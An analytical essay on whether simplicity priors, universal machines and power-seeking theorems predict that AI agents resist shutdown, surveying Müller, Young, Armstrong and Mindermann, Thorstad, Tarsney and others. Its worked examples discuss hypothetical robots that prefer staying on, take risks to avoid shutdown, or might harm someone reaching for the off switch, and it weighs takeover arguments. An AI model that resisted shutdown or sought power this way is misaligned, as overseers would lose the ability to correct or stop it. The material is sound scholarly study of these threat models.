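In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller starts from the observation that contrived machines are hard to simulate. The shutdown machine V needs only k ones to run programs for the ordinary machine U, but U needs a description of V, including the shutdown reward, to run programs for V. Müller's example is like V with k = 1, but with a particular string of a million random bits in place of the shutdown reward. That string has a probability above 1/2 on Müller's machine and about 2^−1,000,000 on a normal one.

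The proposal turns this asymmetry into a random walk. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads random bits. After reading a bit, the machine processes the rest of its input as a different machine would, and the walk moves to that machine. If one of the two possible bits would lead to a non-universal machine, the walk takes the other. Müller hoped that the share of time the walk spends at each machine would settle to a fixed value, whatever the starting point. These shares, called a stationary distribution, could then serve as weights for averaging over machines.

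The walk does seem to handle V correctly. With k = 10, a 0 leads from V to a machine that has already finished, so the walk follows ten 1s from V to U. If U needs a 30-bit description of V, the next 30 random bits have about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching it.

But Müller proved that the set of all universal machines has no stationary distribution. The proof uses an endless chain of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, … Machine Mᵢ reads i bits and turns into U if they are all 0 and into the next machine otherwise. The chance of moving along the chain is 1/2 at M₁, 3/4 at M₂ and 7/8 at M₃. The product of all these chances is about 29%, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least that chance of never coming back. The walk therefore eventually leaves every machine for good, and every machine's long-run share is zero. Müller compares M₁ to a computer virus because most inputs make it produce a modified copy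 of itself.

Smaller sets of machines can have a stationary distribution. In one of Müller's examples, every machine in the set switches to U whenever a chosen string appears in its input. If that string is two bits long, a version of U gets at least a quarter of the total weight. Someone still has to choose U, and could choose V instead.

A second argument applies to these smaller sets too. Any computable renaming of outputs, such as exchanging the codes for Workshop and Off, can be applied to the output of every machine in the set. If one machine could simulate another before the renaming, it can still do so afterwards with the same bits. The renamed set therefore has a stationary distribution whenever the original has one. If the original distribution favours shutdown, the renamed one may favour staying on, and we can't use facts about simulation to choose between them. Müller argues that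 any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave this ambiguity.

The argument is convincing for criteria that depend only on how machines relate to one another. It doesn't rule out criteria that use facts about agents, such as which variables a designer has chosen, because a renaming changes those facts.

With finitely many states, we could also weight every renaming equally, but that only brings back the orbit count, in which it doesn't matter which goals are simplest.

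### Short compilers and averages

A rule that admits only machines with short compilers to and from U still requires someone to choose U. If the rule excludes V, someone who starts from V and applies the same rule will exclude U. Even with a limit of 25 bits on each compiler, the compiler inequality allows the odds on an admitted machine to differ from U's by a factor of up to 2^50, or about 10^15.

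Young instead averages over all universal machines. A *hyperprior* H gives each machine Uᵢ a positive weight, and the probability of x is the weighted average

P_H(x) = sum over i of H(Uᵢ) × P_Uᵢ(x).

Young proves that every such average is the ordinary universal prior of some single machine. That machine could read a code for one of the Uᵢ and then run the rest of its input as a program for Uᵢ. The codes would be about log₂(1/H(Uᵢ)) bits long, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

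Young also proves the converse, that every ordinary universal prior is an average of this kind for some choice of weights, so averaging rules out none of them. For example, if V with k = 10 has weight 0.999, the shutdown reward gets at least 99.8% of the prior.

Equal weights would prevent this, but infinitely many machines can't all have the same positive weight and a finite total. We could give simpler machines more weight, but then we need a machine U on which to measure their simplicity. A description of V on U contains a description of the shutdown reward, while a description of W contains one of the Workshop reward. If the shutdown reward is five bits shorter on U, then V will be about five bits shorter than W and get about 32 times its weight, so the average will share U's bias towards the shutdown reward.

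Young concludes that if some class of machines is especially good for prediction, we can't identify its priors simply as averages with arbitrary weights, because every universal prior is such an average.

The average does let us learn from examples. Each example multiplies a machine's weight by the probability the machine gave it. Suppose the weights initially favour V over W by 16 to 1, and we learn that another agent, built in the same way as ours, has the Workshop goal. That goal has a probability of at least 99.9% on W and at most 0.1% on V, so the odds are now more than 60 to 1 in favour of W. A few known goals could correct a very bad choice of weights, but it is difficult to find out what goals the earlier agents had.

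### Waiting for data

Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, because its effect on predictions fades as data accumulate. They illustrate how quickly data can help with a sequence that repeats one picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. At the start, the limit on a predictor's total error is on the order of a million. Once the predictor has seen the picture, it needs very little more information to predict the rest, so the limit on its future errors is very small.

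A standard theorem about Bayesian learning supports this reply. Any two universal priors, suitably normalised, assign probability zero to the same events, so their predictions almost surely converge as both are updated on the same data. The largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event shrinks to zero.

However, universal priors are uncomputable, because no program can find the shortest program for every string. A real predictor has to use a computable substitute, and two computable substitutes may never agree. An argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows why. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing the bit that the predictor rates less likely, or 0 if there is a tie. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives its next bit a probability above one half, so it gives the infinite sequence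 a probability of zero. Another predictor may give the same sequence a positive probability.

For example, suppose predictor A treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while predictor B gives a 50% chance to coin tosses and a 50% chance to an endless row of 0s. Putnam's sequence for A is the endless row of 0s. After ten 0s, the probability of another 0 is 99.95% according to B and still 50% according to A. As more 0s arrive, B's probability that the row will never end approaches one while A's remains zero, so the same evidence moves them towards complete disagreement on that question.

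Convergence is guaranteed only for uncomputable predictors, and the approximations that people can run may not converge. Defenders of universal priors could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would be a substantive assumption about the world, which a universal prior is meant to avoid.

Convergence helps even less with goals, because a forecast made before the agent acts has no data to correct it. Later data are about the agent's behaviour and may leave its goal uncertain.

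### Inferring a goal from behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a simplicity prior can recover a person's reward function from the person's behaviour. It describes a person as a reward function together with a planner, which is any rule that turns reward functions into policies. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. To make the task as easy as possible, the paper assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state.

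Suppose we know that the robot always shuts down at once. At least four explanations fit.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Choose the best policy for the reward | 1 in Off, 0 elsewhere |
| Choose the worst policy for the reward | −1 in Off, 0 elsewhere |
| Shut down, whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere |
| Choose the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the robot in fact takes, 0 for any other |

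In the second row, the reward favours staying on, but the robot always does the opposite. Further observation can't rule out any row, because they all predict the same behaviour.

A simplicity prior doesn't single out the first row either. The last two explanations take only a few bits more than a description of the policy. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to work out the policy, so none can be much shorter than these two. The first two differ only by a pair of minus signs, so they are nearly the same length. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its negative. They also argue, more tentatively, that the explanation people would accept is longer than the empty ones, because it has to include details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for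 wine.

This is less of a problem if we know something about the planner. If engineers gave the robot a search procedure that maximises a stored reward, then shutting down does show that the reward favours shutdown. But a trained network may have no separate search procedure to inspect. We can also predict that the robot will shut down again in the same situation without knowing its reward, though we need the reward to predict what it will do in a new one.

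The result depends on the language, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. A language could encode the true planner and reward as 00 and make all other pairs extremely long. To exclude such languages, they call a language *c-reasonable* if none of four operations, such as reversing the signs of both planner and reward, lengthens a description by more than c bits. Unlike a rule about compilers, this definition needs no reference machine.

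We can apply the same idea to the robot by calling a language c-reasonable if swapping Off with either of the other two states never lengthens a reward function by more than c bits. If V encodes the shutdown reward in 1 bit and the Workshop reward in 30, it fails this test for any c below 29. The table gives the range of answers that the rule permits, counting only shortest programs and only reward functions with a single highest-reward state.

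| c | Lowest share for staying on | Highest share for staying on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 20% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.95% |

c must be at most one for the rule to guarantee that goals with at least half the weight favour staying. But a language that meets this limit barely distinguishes the three states, so imposing it almost assumes the orbit count. Letting c reach ten bits, which is very little for a real programming language, permits nearly any answer.

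### A dependence that no machine can remove

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. A hypothesis in their framework is a whole universe, made up of the agent's own policy and an environment that may contain other agents. They prove that a simplicity prior over universes always gives positive mutual information between the policy and the environment, so the agent can learn something about each from the other. This is because a universe with two similar agents is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents, since one program can serve for both.

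For ordinary universal priors, changing the machine can't remove this dependence. To see why, suppose the agent chooses each action by tossing a coin, and the environment repeats the action. After n actions there are 2^n possible matching pairs, each with probability 2^−n. A universal prior must assign every such pair at least a fixed fraction f of that probability, however large n is.

Suppose the prior made the policy and the environment independent. The probability of a pair would be the product of two probabilities, one for the actions and one for the environment's response. For at least half of the strings of n bits, both factors are at most 4 × 2^−n, because fewer than a quarter of the strings can exceed that limit for each factor. Their product is at most 16 × 2^−2n, which is too small once 2^n exceeds 16/f. Changing the machine changes f, but every machine leads to this contradiction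 when n is large enough.

This is as robust as a result about universal priors can be, but it implies very little about what an agent will do, because the mutual information can be tiny. A machine like V can put all but a millionth of the weight on one universe, which limits the mutual information over the first hundred two-way choices to about 0.0001 bits.

Mutual information also has no direction. Meulemans and colleagues discuss the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's may have reason to cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If each choice is equally likely overall, the results are as follows.

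| Chance that the other agent chooses the same | Mutual information | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0003 bits | 1.53 | 2.96 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 0.60 | 4.20 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 2.40 | 1.80 |

All three rows are consistent with positive mutual information, but only the last gives a reason to cooperate. For identical copies, the problem description fixes the chance at 100%. For agents that are only somewhat similar, the strength of the dependence matters, and it varies with the reference machine.

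### The orbit result as a claim about priors

Thorstad reads the orbit result as a claim about a whole family of priors, and on that reading we don't have to choose a reference machine. For any prior over finitely many reward functions, at least as many of its permuted versions favour keeping options open as favour the reverse.

This holds even for V, if we cut off its prior at some length to make it finite. The robot's three states have six permutations. Two of them leave nearly all the weight on the goal of being off, and the other four move it to either the goal of being in Dock or the goal of being in Workshop. So four of the six priors strongly favour staying on, and V's own prior is one of the other two.

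Thorstad illustrates his objection that agents act on their own values, not permuted ones, by imagining a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values gives someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If blackmail and murder are added as options, helping is best in only a quarter of the permutations, and with 99 possible crimes it is best in only one in a hundred, but his chance of committing a crime hardly changes.

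Someone worried about AI could answer that we understand how people form their values much better than how a new system would. Thorstad replies that a capable system with reasonably good training would not need to be a perfect moral learner to prefer being shut down to disempowering humanity. They then disagree about how training shapes values, and neither the permutations nor the choice of a reference machine can settle that.

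Thorstad also separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Showing that most permuted priors favour avoiding shutdown would not prove the third claim.

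### Options that every goal prefers

Tarsney proves a result that uses no prior. Suppose one choice gives an agent access to every lottery (an assignment of probabilities to final outcomes) available after another choice, and also to every lottery that differs from one of these by a small enough change in probabilities. Then every expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers the first choice, unless it values all outcomes equally. The proof starts with the best lottery available after the second choice. Moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one gives a lottery with higher expected utility, which is available after the first choice.

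Suppose a robot cares only about whether a customer gets coffee, tea or water. If the robot is off, the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. If it is on, it can move up to ten percentage points from any drink to any other. Unless it is indifferent between the drinks, it does better by staying on, so the choice of reference machine makes no difference. It will also take risks to stay on. If it values coffee at 1 and the other drinks at 0, staying on raises its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6, so it would accept up to a one-in-six risk that the attempt guarantees the customer water.

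Tarsney's result doesn't depend on the reference machine, but it still depends on which outcomes a goal can mention. If the robot's goal can also refer to whether the robot is on, there are six outcomes instead of three, and a robot that values being off above everything else will switch itself off. The theorem no longer applies, because the lottery after shutdown gives no probability to the three outcomes in which the robot is on, and so it cannot be varied in every direction.

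A weaker result covers some of these cases. If the robot can stay on now and still switch off later, staying on gives it every lottery that shutting down does, and some others. Staying on is therefore never worse under any utility function over final outcomes, although a robot that only wants to be off doesn't care when it switches off. Tarsney assumes that indifferent agents choose at random. The robot is then more likely to stay on than to shut down under every universal prior, because some goals with positive weight make it strictly prefer the extra lotteries. But with V and k = 10, at least 99.9% of the weight is on a goal that leaves the robot indifferent, so it stays on with probability at most 50.05%.

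In practice, most choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney handles some of these cases by permuting the outcomes, but those results rely on the permutation symmetry that a simplicity prior lacks.

Even with that symmetry, some pairs of options can't be ranked by power. Tarsney's proof compares two such options. In terms of the drinks example, the first lets the robot rule out one drink and leave the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise one drink's probability to 60% and leave the others at 20% each.

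| The robot's goal | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
|---|---|---|
| One drink is worth 0, the others 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| One drink is worth 1, the others 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If we treat the three drinks alike, we still don't know which kind of goal is more common, so we can't predict which option a randomly chosen agent will prefer. With a simplicity prior we can, but the prediction depends on the machine. A goal with one good drink is short to write if unlisted drinks have a value of 0 by default, whereas a goal with one bad drink is short if the default is 1.

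These gaps matter less if an agent could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No goal ranks any other position above absolute power, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If future agents instead live among many others of similar strength, seeking power will usually be risky and may require giving up other things they want. Tarsney says the results may then be of relatively little use for predicting what those agents will do.

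Tarsney quotes a more general objection from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, that some definitions of power make its value trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney answers that simple results can still be informative. His cover survival and information gathering as special cases, and they show that agents will sometimes give up something else to gain power.

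According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humans could reduce those options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Whether the robot would harm a customer who reached for its switch depends on how much it values the customer's welfare, which a goal defined only in terms of drinks doesn't specify.
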